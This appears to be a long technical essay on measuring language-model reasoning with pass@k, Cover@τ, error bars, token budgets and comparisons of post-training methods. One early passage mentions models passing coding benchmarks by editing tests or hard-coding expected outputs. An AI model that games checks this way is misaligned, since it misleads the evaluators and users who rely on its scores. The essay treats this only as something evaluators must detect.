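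Guessing is much less of a problem on coding benchmarks because a random program will almost never pass a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues still found crossovers on these benchmarks, so a base model can overtake a trained one without guessing. But Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its distilled starting checkpoint on most versions of LiveCodeBench with up to 1,024 attempts. Skywork-OR1-7B also kept its lead on the newest version tested, and at large k the lead came only from medium and hard problems. The starting checkpoint and the training recipe therefore seem to affect whether a crossover occurs, even when guessing rarely succeeds.

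A wrong program can still pass tests that don't cover the inputs on which it fails. A model can also pass by breaking the task's rules, for instance by editing the tests or hard-coding the expected outputs. Evaluators should count such an attempt as a failure at any k.

### Counting only repeatable successes

Another way to discount luck is to require a minimum success rate. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) defines Cover@τ as the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ per attempt. In the earlier example, the base model solved every problem with probability 0.2, and the trained model solved 70% of them with probability 0.9 and the rest never. The base model's score therefore falls from 100% on Cover@0.1 to 0% on Cover@0.5, while the trained model scores 70% on both.

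Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of this curve:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ

The formula holds because a problem with success probability p counts towards Cover@τ for every τ up to p. The integral of k(1 − τ)^(k−1) from 0 to p is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and averaging this over problems gives pass@k. The weights follow the Beta(1, k) distribution. At k = 1 they are equal, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. At k = 64, 96% of the weight falls on values of τ below 0.05, so pass@64 depends almost entirely on how many problems a model solves at least occasionally.

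Dragoi and colleagues tested this on probability problems from the OMEGA benchmark, whose test set had only 30 different answers. Their starting checkpoint, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. Random guessing among the 30 answers would solve 99% of the problems with 1/64 as many attempts, so the perfect score is almost no evidence of the model's ability. On a version with less familiar problems, the starting checkpoint was well ahead of the trained models at large k, but its coverage dropped sharply when problems counted as solved only if at least 2.5% of attempts were correct.

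The required success rate also changed which training algorithm looked best. The researchers trained models on two kinds of algebra problem and tested them on integration.

| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% |
| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% |
| PPO | 57.9% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% |

GRPO scored highest on pass@1 and Cover@0.2, but KL-Cov, a method designed to stop outputs becoming too uniform, scored highest on Cover@0.8. KL-Cov beat PPO by less than a point on Cover@0.8, so the clearer finding is that GRPO scored well below both. Averaged across five OMEGA tasks, KL-Cov scored highest on all three measures.

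A success threshold can screen out random guesses. With 30 possible answers, 64 blind guesses produce about two correct answers on average and practically never reach the 13 needed for the 20% success rate that Cover@0.2 requires. But the threshold doesn't check the reasoning, as Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge, so a faulty method that reliably gives the right answer still passes. The threshold can also exclude real solutions, such as a valid proof found once in a thousand attempts, which is useful to anyone with a proof checker.

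### Answer formats that allow many attempts

Multiple-choice questions are unsuitable for pass@k beyond a few attempts, and so are open questions with only a few plausible answers, such as the OMEGA probability problems. Yue and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from both of their image benchmarks.

When the list of possible answers is longer, the chance that blind guessing gets at least one correct answer in k attempts stays below 5% as long as k is no more than about a twentieth of the number of possible answers. For AIME, that limit is about 50 attempts. An evaluator who uses more can still get useful results by reporting how many attempts succeeded on each problem and having people read the solutions to problems with only one or two successes.

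Answers such as formulas are harder to guess but also harder to grade. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), a strict rule-based grader and a model judge disagreed on 17.9% of problems whose answers could take many forms, but on only 0.7% of AIME problems. Most of the disagreements came from the rule-based grader rejecting correct answers or from errors in the answer key. At large k, however, wrongly accepted answers are the greater danger. If a grader has an independent 1% chance of accepting each wrong answer, a model that is always wrong has a 63% chance of getting credit for a problem within 100 attempts.

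Evaluators can allow hundreds or thousands of attempts on programming problems with thorough tests, provided the model can't change the tests. Formal proofs are safer still, because a proof checker verifies every step. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a solution left out a rule that it needed for one step. Model judges accepted the step, apparently filling in the missing rule, but a formal verifier rejected it. Even if only one attempt in 10,000 passes a proof checker, that attempt is a real proof, as long as the formal statement matches the original problem.

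## Choosing k and estimating the score

When a benchmark's answers are hard to guess, an evaluator can allow many attempts, but how many to count depends on the claim the score has to support.

| Claim | Score to report | Value of k |
|---|---|---|
| A user who asks once will probably get a correct answer | pass@1 | 1, averaged over many attempts to reduce noise |
| The system can repeat a job without supervision | pass^k | the number of runs that all have to succeed |
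| The system can find a solution if a reliable verifier checks each attempt | pass@k | the budget per problem divided by the cost per attempt |
| Training made new problems solvable | pass@k for the starting checkpoint and the trained model, with counts for each problem | every value up to the largest affordable one |

For a search, suppose a developer will spend up to $2 on each programming problem, and each attempt costs 5 cents, including the tests. Then k is 40. The average bill will be lower if the search stops at the first success, which takes about 10 attempts on average when each attempt has a success probability of p = 0.1. If the verifier is unreliable, the developer should score the whole system with its actual selector, because pass@k is only an upper bound on the system's success rate.

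Pass^k measures how reliably an agent repeats the same task. Yao and colleagues' customer-service agent succeeded eight times in a row on about a quarter of its tasks. It would complete eight different tasks drawn at random only about 2% of the time, because the draw would usually include a task that it often fails. For a stream of different requests, pass@1 is therefore the right starting point, and pass^k would overstate the agent's reliability.

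Evaluators should fix k before they see any results. When two curves cross, anyone who chooses k afterwards can also choose the winner.

### How far to extend the curve

Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 attempts. They concede that random token sampling would eventually produce a correct solution if k were astronomically large, but they consider 128 or 1,024 attempts realistic. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, stop at 32. They argue that a larger k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer, adds noise and makes models harder to tell apart.

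These choices of k measure different things because k acts roughly as a threshold on p. A model has an even chance of solving a problem within k attempts when p is about 0.69/k, which is 2.2% for 32 attempts and 0.07% for 1,024. So pass@32 mostly counts problems that the model solves at least once in about 50 attempts, while pass@1024 also includes problems that it solves about once in 1,500. A score at 32 attempts can't show that training preserved the rarer solutions.

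The objection about luck is serious for answers that a model can guess, and much weaker for programs and formal proofs. The evidence is mixed on whether a larger k makes it easier to tell models apart. Le and colleagues report that their training method's lead widened as k grew. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite from a comparison of GRPO with fine-tuning on a model's own correct solutions. On grade-school problems, GRPO led by about 6 points with one attempt, but there was no detectable difference with 8 or 32. All the models solved about 97% of these problems within 32 attempts, which left little room for a difference. But on harder problems, where no model reached 67% within 16 attempts, the difference was also undetectable from four attempts on.

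A small gap between two models at large k may reflect a real similarity rather than a fault in the measurement. If both models solve about the same share of problems within 1,000 attempts, anyone making a claim about coverage needs to know that. An evaluator can estimate noise separately.

### What zero successes show

However large k is, a run of failures can't prove that a problem is beyond a model. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the failures are compatible with any p for which this probability is at least 0.05. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

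p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

| Attempts, all failed | Highest compatible p |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The approximation gives 37.5% for eight attempts, so the table uses the exact value instead. A model that fails all 256 attempts might still have p = 1.2%, and would then almost certainly solve the problem within 1,000 attempts.

A model that fails a problem in a few attempts may still be able to solve it. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) gave 20 released models trained with reinforcement learning, and the reasoning models they started from, eight attempts at each of a set of physics problems. It then checked 121 cases in which only the trained model had succeeded. The starting model solved 87 of them within 56 more attempts. Most of the other 34 differences disappeared when the models generated new answers or were only differences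 in the form of the answer. Only three held up as real differences in physics.

The 3/n bound also covers only one problem at a time. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems and a model solves each with p = 1%. After 256 attempts at each, about eight will still be unsolved, although they are no harder than the others. To get a bound that holds for every unsolved problem at once, an evaluator has to replace 0.05 with 0.05/100, which raises the bound from 3/n to about 7.6/n, or 3% for 256 attempts.

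### Problems, attempts and error bars

A score can be off because the model's answers vary or because the benchmark contains one set of problems rather than another. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two:

total variance = variance from the choice of problems + variance from the model's answers

More attempts reduce only the second term. If a claim is about these particular problems, such as a list of open conjectures, only the second term matters. But most claims are about ability in general, so the first term matters too.

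Comparing two models problem by problem removes much of the noise, because similar models tend to fail on the same problems. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, the 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues published with Codex. With one answer per problem and a separate error bar for each model, two models that each solve about half of the problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. If the evaluator averages many answers per problem and compares the models on each problem, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

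Averaging over more attempts improves precision less at large k. When nearly every problem's chance of being solved within k attempts is close to 0 or 1, the number of problems limits the precision. A pass@k of 60% on the 30 problems of one AIME competition has a 95% interval of about 17 points either way, however many attempts the model gets.

A common mistake is to count attempts as if they were separate problems. With 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, an evaluator has 1,920 results. If half of them are correct, treating all 1,920 as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 points. But if the model always solves 15 problems and never solves the other 15, the results contain no more information than one attempt per problem, and the standard error is 9.1 points.

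The usual remedy is to bootstrap by problem. The evaluator draws 30 problems at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, keeps every attempt by both models on each drawn problem, and recalculates the difference between the models' pass@k scores. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) uses this method with 10,000 repetitions, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) keeps all 20 of an agent's attempts at a task together. Drawing the attempts with repeats as well would add an error, because duplicates can take the place of a rare success and lower the estimated coverage.

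Even this bootstrap can understate the uncertainty when few problems separate the models. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, four AIME 2024 problems separated the two models, and all four favoured the base model. A bootstrap on these results gives the base model a lead of 3 to 27 points, which excludes zero. But if gains and losses were equally likely, four differences would all favour the same model one time in eight. The bootstrap doesn't account for this because it only redraws problems from the sample, and none of those favoured the trained model.

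Too few attempts also make the score noisy. When n = k, each problem scores either 0 or 1. For a problem with p = 1%, the true pass@64 is 0.47. The exact formula in *One Success Isn't Reliability* gives its estimate a standard error of 0.50 with 64 attempts and 0.22 with 256. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) advises drawing two to four times as many attempts as the largest k. An evaluator with 256 attempts per problem should therefore not rely much on the curve beyond about k = 128.

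### Related problems and training seeds

Problems may also come in groups. GSM-Symbolic generates many versions of grade-school problems from templates. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much a small model's score varied between random sets of 100 problems. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 versions each. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, which is still too low because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much scores vary between templates.

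Qiu got better results by borrowing that information from other data. The method multiplies the width of the interval by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of problems per template and ρ is how strongly results on the same template are correlated. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.74, the interval becomes 2.8 times as wide. For pass@1, the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. For pass@16, the figure fell to 76% in the worst case, so evaluators don't yet have a well-tested correction for many-attempt scores. The simplest protection is to use more templates and fewer versions of each. The effect is weaker when groups are less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, 40 tasks from two repositories were worth about 26 tasks chosen at random.

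Random seeds add another source of error when the claim is about a training method, but not when it is about one released model. Training again with the same recipe and a different seed produces a different model, and extra attempts with the first model don't measure how much the two differ. Suppose three runs raise pass@k by 2, 4 and 6 points. The average gain is 4 points, but with only three runs the 95% interval extends about 5 points either way, so it includes zero.

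Rath and colleagues trained three models per method and kept the results from all three together when they resampled the hard problems. They calculated the smallest effect their grade-school test could reliably detect, which was about 2 points for pass@1 and 2 to 3 points for pass@8 and pass@32. Evaluators who report no difference should publish the same figure for their own test, because a test that can only detect large effects will often miss smaller ones.

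### Bayesian intervals

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, recommend replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of average accuracy. They start by treating every success probability as equally likely, update on the observed answers, and report the mean with an interval. In a simulation with 30 problems and two models whose true averages were 60.8% and 62.1%, 80 attempts per problem gave the correct ranking only 84% of the time, and reaching about 95% took 199. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) suggests ranking models this close by the lower end of each interval, or reporting the probability that one is better than the other.

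Hariri and colleagues also found that rankings by pass@k took longer to settle. But they defined the correct ranking as the ranking by average accuracy. A score that measures coverage will be slower to match that ranking, and may legitimately differ from it. Their result supports averaging when the claim is about pass@1, but provides little evidence about whether a model can find rare solutions. Their interval covers only variation in the model's answers, so it doesn't show which model would lead on new problems.

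Assuming that all success probabilities are equally likely would be a poor choice for estimating coverage. After 64 failures in 64 attempts, it implies a 94% chance that the model will solve the problem within 1,024 attempts. That high estimate comes almost entirely from the assumption, which gives no special weight to p = 0.

### Predicting large k from few attempts

Drawing 10,000 attempts per problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers also try to predict large-k scores from small samples. A common method plots pass@k against k on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line through the points. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that these predictions were often poor and could exceed 100%. The points aren't independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and a curve that looks straight at small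 k may bend at larger k. An older method that sorts success rates into bins consistently underestimated scores at large k.

Their own method assumes that the success probabilities across problems follow a beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. It chooses the parameters that make the observed counts of successes most likely, and predicts

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β)

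where B is the beta function. It also gives each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, because hard problems determine the curve at large k. On mathematics, programming and harmful-request datasets with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, its predictions were closest to the measured scores.

The method still can't recover information that the sample lacks. Suppose one model has no chance of solving a fifth of the problems, and another solves each of them once in 10,000 attempts on average. With 64 attempts per problem, both will almost always have zero successes on that fifth, so any prediction that distinguishes them comes from the assumed curve. With 10,000 attempts, the second model will solve about 63% of those problems and the first will still solve none. A beta distribution always predicts that pass@k will approach 100% as k grows, which is wrong for the first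 model. Kazdan and colleagues note that they also can't test success rates below 1 in 10,000 with their data.

Extrapolation is therefore useful for planning how many attempts to run. It can't establish a crossover or an expansion, since both may depend on the few problems where the sample contains no successes. The method also assumes independent attempts with a fixed p, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn from earlier failures.

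### Settings that change the score

Temperature alone can change pass@k a lot. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.1 to the correct first step and 0.9 to a wrong one, and solves the problem if and only if it takes the correct step. At temperature 1, its pass@32 on this problem is 97%. At 0.6, the probability of the correct step falls to 0.025 and pass@32 falls to 56%. If the more likely step were the correct one, the lower temperature would instead raise pass@1 from 90% to 97.5%.

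A pass@32 from Le and colleagues, who sampled at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95, is not comparable with one from Rath and colleagues, who sampled at temperature 1.0 without removing any tokens. Using the same temperature for both models is the simplest control, but it may suit one of them better. An evaluator can also test several temperatures on separate problems, choose the best for each model and each k, and report those results alongside the results at a shared temperature. Choosing temperatures on the test problems would favour whichever model was tested at more of them. An evaluator can handle prompts the same way.

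The token limit matters because most evaluators count an unfinished answer as wrong. For a single attempt,

pass@1 = share of attempts that finish × share of finished attempts that are correct

If training raises the share of answers that finish within the token limit from 60% to 90%, but the share of finished answers that are correct stays at 70%, pass@1 rises from 42% to 63% even though the finished answers are no more accurate. *What Outcome RL Buys* measured this effect in its 20 released models. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how often answers finished accounted for about 82% of the total change in score. On problems where the trained models had done better at 4,000 tokens, the starting models' success rate rose from 44% to 80% when they got 64,000 tokens, passing the trained models' 68%.

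Training can also make a model less likely to finish its answers within a token limit. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B finished only 65% of its answers within 2,000 tokens, compared with 98% for its base model. *What Outcome RL Buys* recommends comparing models at or above the token limit used in training. Evaluators should also publish the share of unfinished attempts so that readers can tell when a limit has affected the result.

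Evaluators also need to state when sampling stops. If they stop at the first success on each problem and divide that problem's successes by its attempts, the estimate is too high on average. With p = 0.1, it averages 0.26, because a success on the first attempt counts as 100%. Giving every problem a fixed number of attempts avoids this error.

### Equal attempts and equal tokens

Two models evaluated at the same k may use very different amounts of computation. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) argues that a comparison between a base model and a trained one is well posed only if the inference budget is an explicit axis, because the result at one budget may not hold at another.

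In a hypothetical benchmark, half the problems are easy and half are hard. The starting checkpoint solves each easy problem with probability 0.4 and each hard one with probability 0.02, using 2,000 tokens per attempt. Training raises these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05 but lengthens each attempt to 8,000 tokens.

| Comparison | Starting checkpoint | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt each | 21% | 48% |
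| 8 attempts each | 57% | 67% |
| 32 attempts each | 74% | 90% |
| 8,000 tokens each (4 attempts and 1) | 47% | 48% |
| 64,000 tokens each (32 attempts and 8) | 74% | 67% |
| 256,000 tokens each (128 attempts and 32) | 96% | 90% |

The trained model is more likely to solve every problem on any one attempt, so it scores higher whenever both models get the same k. But the starting checkpoint can make four attempts with the tokens the trained model uses for one. On a hard problem, at least one of those four attempts succeeds 7.8% of the time, compared with 5% for the trained model's single attempt. A developer with a reliable verifier and a fixed budget of 64,000 tokens per problem should therefore use the starting checkpoint. Its advantage at this budget doesn't mean that training lost any solutions. To test for lost or new solutions, the evaluator should compare the models at equal k, with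 a token limit that lets both finish.

The adjustment can favour the trained model instead. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) used the same prompt template and a 16,000-token limit to compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised pass@1 by 7.2 points, shortened outputs by 25% and cut the share of truncated answers from 9.6% to 1.6%. The trained model can make 16 attempts with the tokens the starting model needs for 12, so a comparison at equal k understates its advantage for a user who pays by the token.

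Attempts vary in length, and those on hard problems are often longer, so dividing the budget by the benchmark's average length can give the wrong number of attempts. The evaluator can get a more accurate score by putting the recorded attempts at each problem in random order and keeping those that finish before the token budget runs out. The problem counts as solved if any of these succeeded. Averaging over many random orders gives the score for that budget. This works only if the evaluator recorded the length and result of every attempt and drew enough attempts to use up the budget.

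## Comparing post-training methods

When researchers train two copies of a model with different methods, the higher-scoring copy may have learned more or only lost less of its original ability. Researchers need the starting checkpoint's score to tell which, but some comparisons omit it or measure it badly.

### GRPO and rejection sampling

In October 2026, Rath and colleagues compared GRPO without a KL penalty to rejection-sampling fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model writes eight solutions to each problem, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model learns to imitate the shortest correct one. A variant of this method added a penalty for drifting from the starting checkpoint. They trained on 1,500 GSM8K problems, each of which the starting model had solved in one to seven of eight attempts. They used three seeds per method and tested the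 models on 100 new GSM8K problems.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.634 | 0.914 | 0.969 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.571 | 0.910 | 0.972 |
| Rejection sampling with drift penalty | 0.574 | 0.908 | 0.967 |

The 95% intervals for pass@1 overlap slightly, although the paper states that they don't. GRPO's begins at 0.598 and rejection sampling's ends at 0.605. A paired comparison on the same problems is more precise and gives GRPO a lead of 4.5 to 7.1 points. No clear difference remained at 8 or 32 attempts.

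However, the variety of the models' outputs moved in opposite directions in every seed. The number of different final answers per problem fell by 1.30 with GRPO and rose by 0.56 with rejection sampling. Much of this is a side effect of accuracy, because a model that is right more often gives fewer different wrong answers. So Rath and colleagues also measured what share of the three-word sequences in correct solutions were unique. The share was 0.436 for GRPO and 0.512 for rejection sampling, and the gap was nearly the same after they cut every solution to 157 words.

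Pass@k can't detect such a difference because it depends only on how often attempts succeed, so a good pass@32 is no evidence that training preserved variety. But the three-word measure mostly captures wording, and differently worded solutions may use the same method, so GRPO may not have narrowed the range of methods.

Readers need the starting checkpoint's score to tell whether one method's lead over another with one attempt is an improvement. On GSM8K, GRPO raised pass@1 by about 5 points and rejection sampling lowered it by 1 to 2, so most of GRPO's lead was a real gain. GRPO also beat rejection sampling with one or two attempts on 100 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, which the training had not covered. But this lead doesn't show progress on hard problems, because the starting checkpoint had a higher average than every trained model at every k up to 16. Rejection sampling was 3 to 3.5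 points below the checkpoint with up to four attempts, a statistically significant loss. GRPO was 0.7 points below it with one attempt and 3.7 points below with 16, and neither difference was significant.

This study is weak evidence about which method is better in general, because it is small and tests only one small model. A logging error destroyed the GSM8K outputs for one seed of each method, so the paired comparison and the wording analysis use only the two remaining seeds. The methods also differ in several ways. GRPO learns from wrong attempts as well as correct ones, and imitating only the shortest solution may have made rejection sampling perform worse.

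### Six algorithms and one ceiling

Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms using a score they call the sampling efficiency gap:

gap = base model's pass@256 − trained model's pass@1

For each algorithm, Qwen2.5-7B was trained and tested on the Omni-MATH problems described earlier. A gap of zero means that the trained model solves the same share of problems in one attempt as the base model does in 256. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

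| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 58.9 |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% | 41.0 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 41.1 |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% | 42.3 |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% | 42.6 |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% | 44.0 |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% | 45.3 |

In the paper's text, Yue and colleagues report gaps of 42.6 to 43.9 points and name RLOO as the best at 42.6. Their scores imply a wider range, from 41.0 to 45.3, with DAPO at 42.6. Every gap is above 40 points either way, and they conclude from this that the algorithms perform similarly and are far from optimal.

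Ranking the six algorithms by the gap gives the same order as ranking them by pass@1, because each gap is measured from the same base-model pass@256. The gap also gives a scale for their gains. The base model's own gap is 58.9 points, and the algorithms closed between 23% and 30% of it.

That scale uses the base model's pass@256, which Yue and colleagues treat as an approximate upper bound, but a trained model can exceed it. Three of the trained models slightly exceeded it on these problems, and all six did on MATH500, though those differences amount to a few problems and may be chance. The figure also rises with lucky answers and depends on an arbitrary k. With 1,024 attempts it would be higher, and every algorithm would look further from optimal without having changed. This figure is a reasonable way to express how much room for improvement remains, as long as the report gives the k and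 doesn't call it a limit.

The finding that the algorithms perform similarly also depends on when training stopped. GRPO's figures in the table come from step 150 of the run described earlier. At step 450, GRPO would rank first instead of fifth on pass@1, and last instead of fourth on pass@256. The paper doesn't give results at step 450 for the other five algorithms.

Algorithms can also use very different amounts of computation per step. DAPO had the highest pass@1 on the training problems, but it drew three to six times as many samples per batch as the other algorithms. Two versions of one algorithm can have similar pass@1 but different pass@k at larger k. When Yue and colleagues added a small KL penalty to GRPO, pass@1 hardly changed, but pass@128 was much lower.

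### Sharpened sampling as a control

If reinforcement learning mainly sharpens a model's outputs, sharpening the base model's outputs directly should give similar scores. Karan and Du tested this with power sampling, which draws whole outputs approximately from the power distribution described earlier. Sampling from it exactly would require adding up a weight for every possible text, so they used Metropolis-Hastings, a standard algorithm that compares only two texts at a time.

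The model first writes a draft. The algorithm picks a random position, and the model rewrites everything after it. The new version replaces the old one with probability

min{1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)]}

where p is the base model's probability for the whole text and q is the probability of proposing one version when starting from the other. If the model writes its proposals at temperature 1, the fraction simplifies to (p(new)/p(old))^(α−1). With α = 4, a more probable rewrite always replaces the draft, and one that is half as probable replaces it one time in eight. After enough repetitions, the result is close to a draw from the power distribution.

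Karan and Du used α = 4, sampled proposals at a temperature of 0.25, and generated each answer in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten rewriting steps per block. The algorithm doesn't use an answer key, so its final text counts as one attempt. They compared the algorithm with models trained with GRPO on MATH problems.

| One-attempt score | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval |
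|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 49.8% | 32.9% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 70.6% | 62.2% |
| GRPO-trained model | 78.5% | 53.7% | 74.0% | 56.1% |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved more than 85% of GRPO's gain without training. It outperformed GRPO on HumanEval, which GRPO's training data did not cover. With several attempts at each MATH500 problem, it scored higher than the GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and with many attempts it matched the base model, so it preserved the base model's coverage. Lowering the temperature achieved 67% of GRPO's gain for one model and 54% for the other, without extra compute.

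Karan and Du report power sampling's largest lead over GRPO, nearly 60 points on HumanEval, for a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. But GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so the size of the lead is poor evidence for power sampling.

Karan and Du calculate that the method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500, where answers averaged 679 tokens. By their formula, the multiplier grows with answer length and would reach 40 for an answer that fills their 3,072-token limit. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by rewriting mainly from points where the model is uncertain.

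Because power sampling takes that much compute, it should also be compared with a majority vote over several ordinary attempts. Results from Mittal and colleagues allow a rough comparison. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one power sample scored 65.8% on MATH-500, and a vote over 16 ordinary attempts scored 66.3%. On Minerva, power sampling scored 30.7% and voting scored 27.2%. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AIME 2024, power sampling scored 27.6% and voting scored 37.8%.

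### The case for a task reward

Mittal and colleagues wrote their April 2026 paper partly as a reply to the idea that sharpening explains the gains from reinforcement learning. They compared power sampling with training on a reward for correct answers. Each cell below gives the score with one attempt, then with 16.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Trained on correctness |
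|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 58.3% / 87.5% | 65.8% / 85.5% | 66.9% / 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Minerva | 23.0% / 47.8% | 30.7% / 44.2% | 27.2% / 47.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5% / 45.6% | 27.6% / 52.2% | 40.9% / 66.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 27.6% / 40.0% | 24.4% / 31.1% | 32.2% / 52.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 9.4% / 21.1% | 6.9% / 21.1% | 16.6% / 32.2% |

Power sampling kept up on the two easier benchmarks. On the three competitions, with one attempt per problem, it scored below ordinary sampling. Training on correctness raised scores there with either one or 16 attempts.

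Mittal and colleagues argue that the most probable text is often a bad answer. Every extra token lowers a text's probability, so sharpening favours short outputs. A wrong answer of 10 tokens, each with probability 0.5, is about 37 times as probable as a correct solution of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B to maximise the likelihood of its own outputs, its MATH-500 score rose to 63.5% and then fell to 19.6%. When they removed the advantage of short outputs by scoring texts of a fixed length, the model still scored 60.0% at the end of training.

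One of the paper's own controls weakens the comparison with power sampling. At α = 1, the power distribution is the model's ordinary distribution, so power sampling and ordinary sampling should score the same. But power sampling scored 47.7% on MATH-500, against 58.3% for ordinary sampling, and 16.0% on AIME 2025, against 27.6%. Something in the implementation or settings lowered accuracy before any sharpening took place. Sharpening improved one-attempt scores on all five benchmarks relative to power sampling at α = 1. Adding the missing points back, which is a crude correction, would put power sampling ahead of the trained model on AIME 2025, though still behind it on AIME 2024 and HMMT.

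The choice of checkpoint also matters. The best checkpoint from training on likelihood alone scored 28.5% on AIME 2025 with one attempt and 53.3% with 16. The best checkpoint from training on correctness scored 29.0% and 48.9%. With only 30 problems, neither difference means much, but the likelihood-trained model had collapsed by the end of its run and the other had not. Mittal and colleagues therefore have stronger evidence that a correctness reward makes training reliable than that sharpening can't match it on hard problems. Sixteen attempts are also too few to settle questions about coverage. Karan and Du themselves noted in a 2026 conference talk that how far sharpening dominates can depend on the setting.

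Power sampling is most useful as a control on benchmarks where it works well. If a new training method can't beat power sampling on MATH500, a high score there is little evidence that the method does more than sharpen the model's outputs.

### Baselines that were too low

A control can also mislead when researchers measure it badly. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested many published models with the same software and with sampling settings tuned for each model. Its results can be compared with those of two papers already discussed, since all three tested Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 before and after reinforcement learning.

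| Tested by | Before training | After training | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 34.5% | 74.4% | 39.9 points |
| Karan and Du | 49.8% | 74.0% | 24.2 points |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 64.6% | 77.9% | 13.3 points |

The three trained models come from different training runs, but their scores are within 4 points of each other, while the scores for the same untrained model are 30 points apart. So the apparent benefit of training varies threefold, mostly because of how the researchers prompted and sampled the base model. Yue and colleagues deliberately used a bare prompt, so the lower figures aren't necessarily errors. But a gain of 40 points over a bare prompt includes whatever a better prompt would have achieved without training.

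Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including some that reported gains from random rewards or from a single training example. Most of the papers reported a score before training that was well below the official figure or the one from standardised tests, which left the real improvement unclear. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than its starting checkpoint does when tested properly.

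Hochlehnert and colleagues also measured how much scores vary for the same model. On AIME 2024, one-attempt scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across runs. Changing the temperature shifted some models' scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on different computer clusters shifted one model's score by up to 8. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on benchmarks this small.

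All the figures below are one-attempt scores on AIME 2024. Many reinforcement-learning projects started from the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, later tested some of the resulting models independently, averaging 32 runs. The starting model scored 28.7% in their test.

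| Trained model | Developers' figure | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% |

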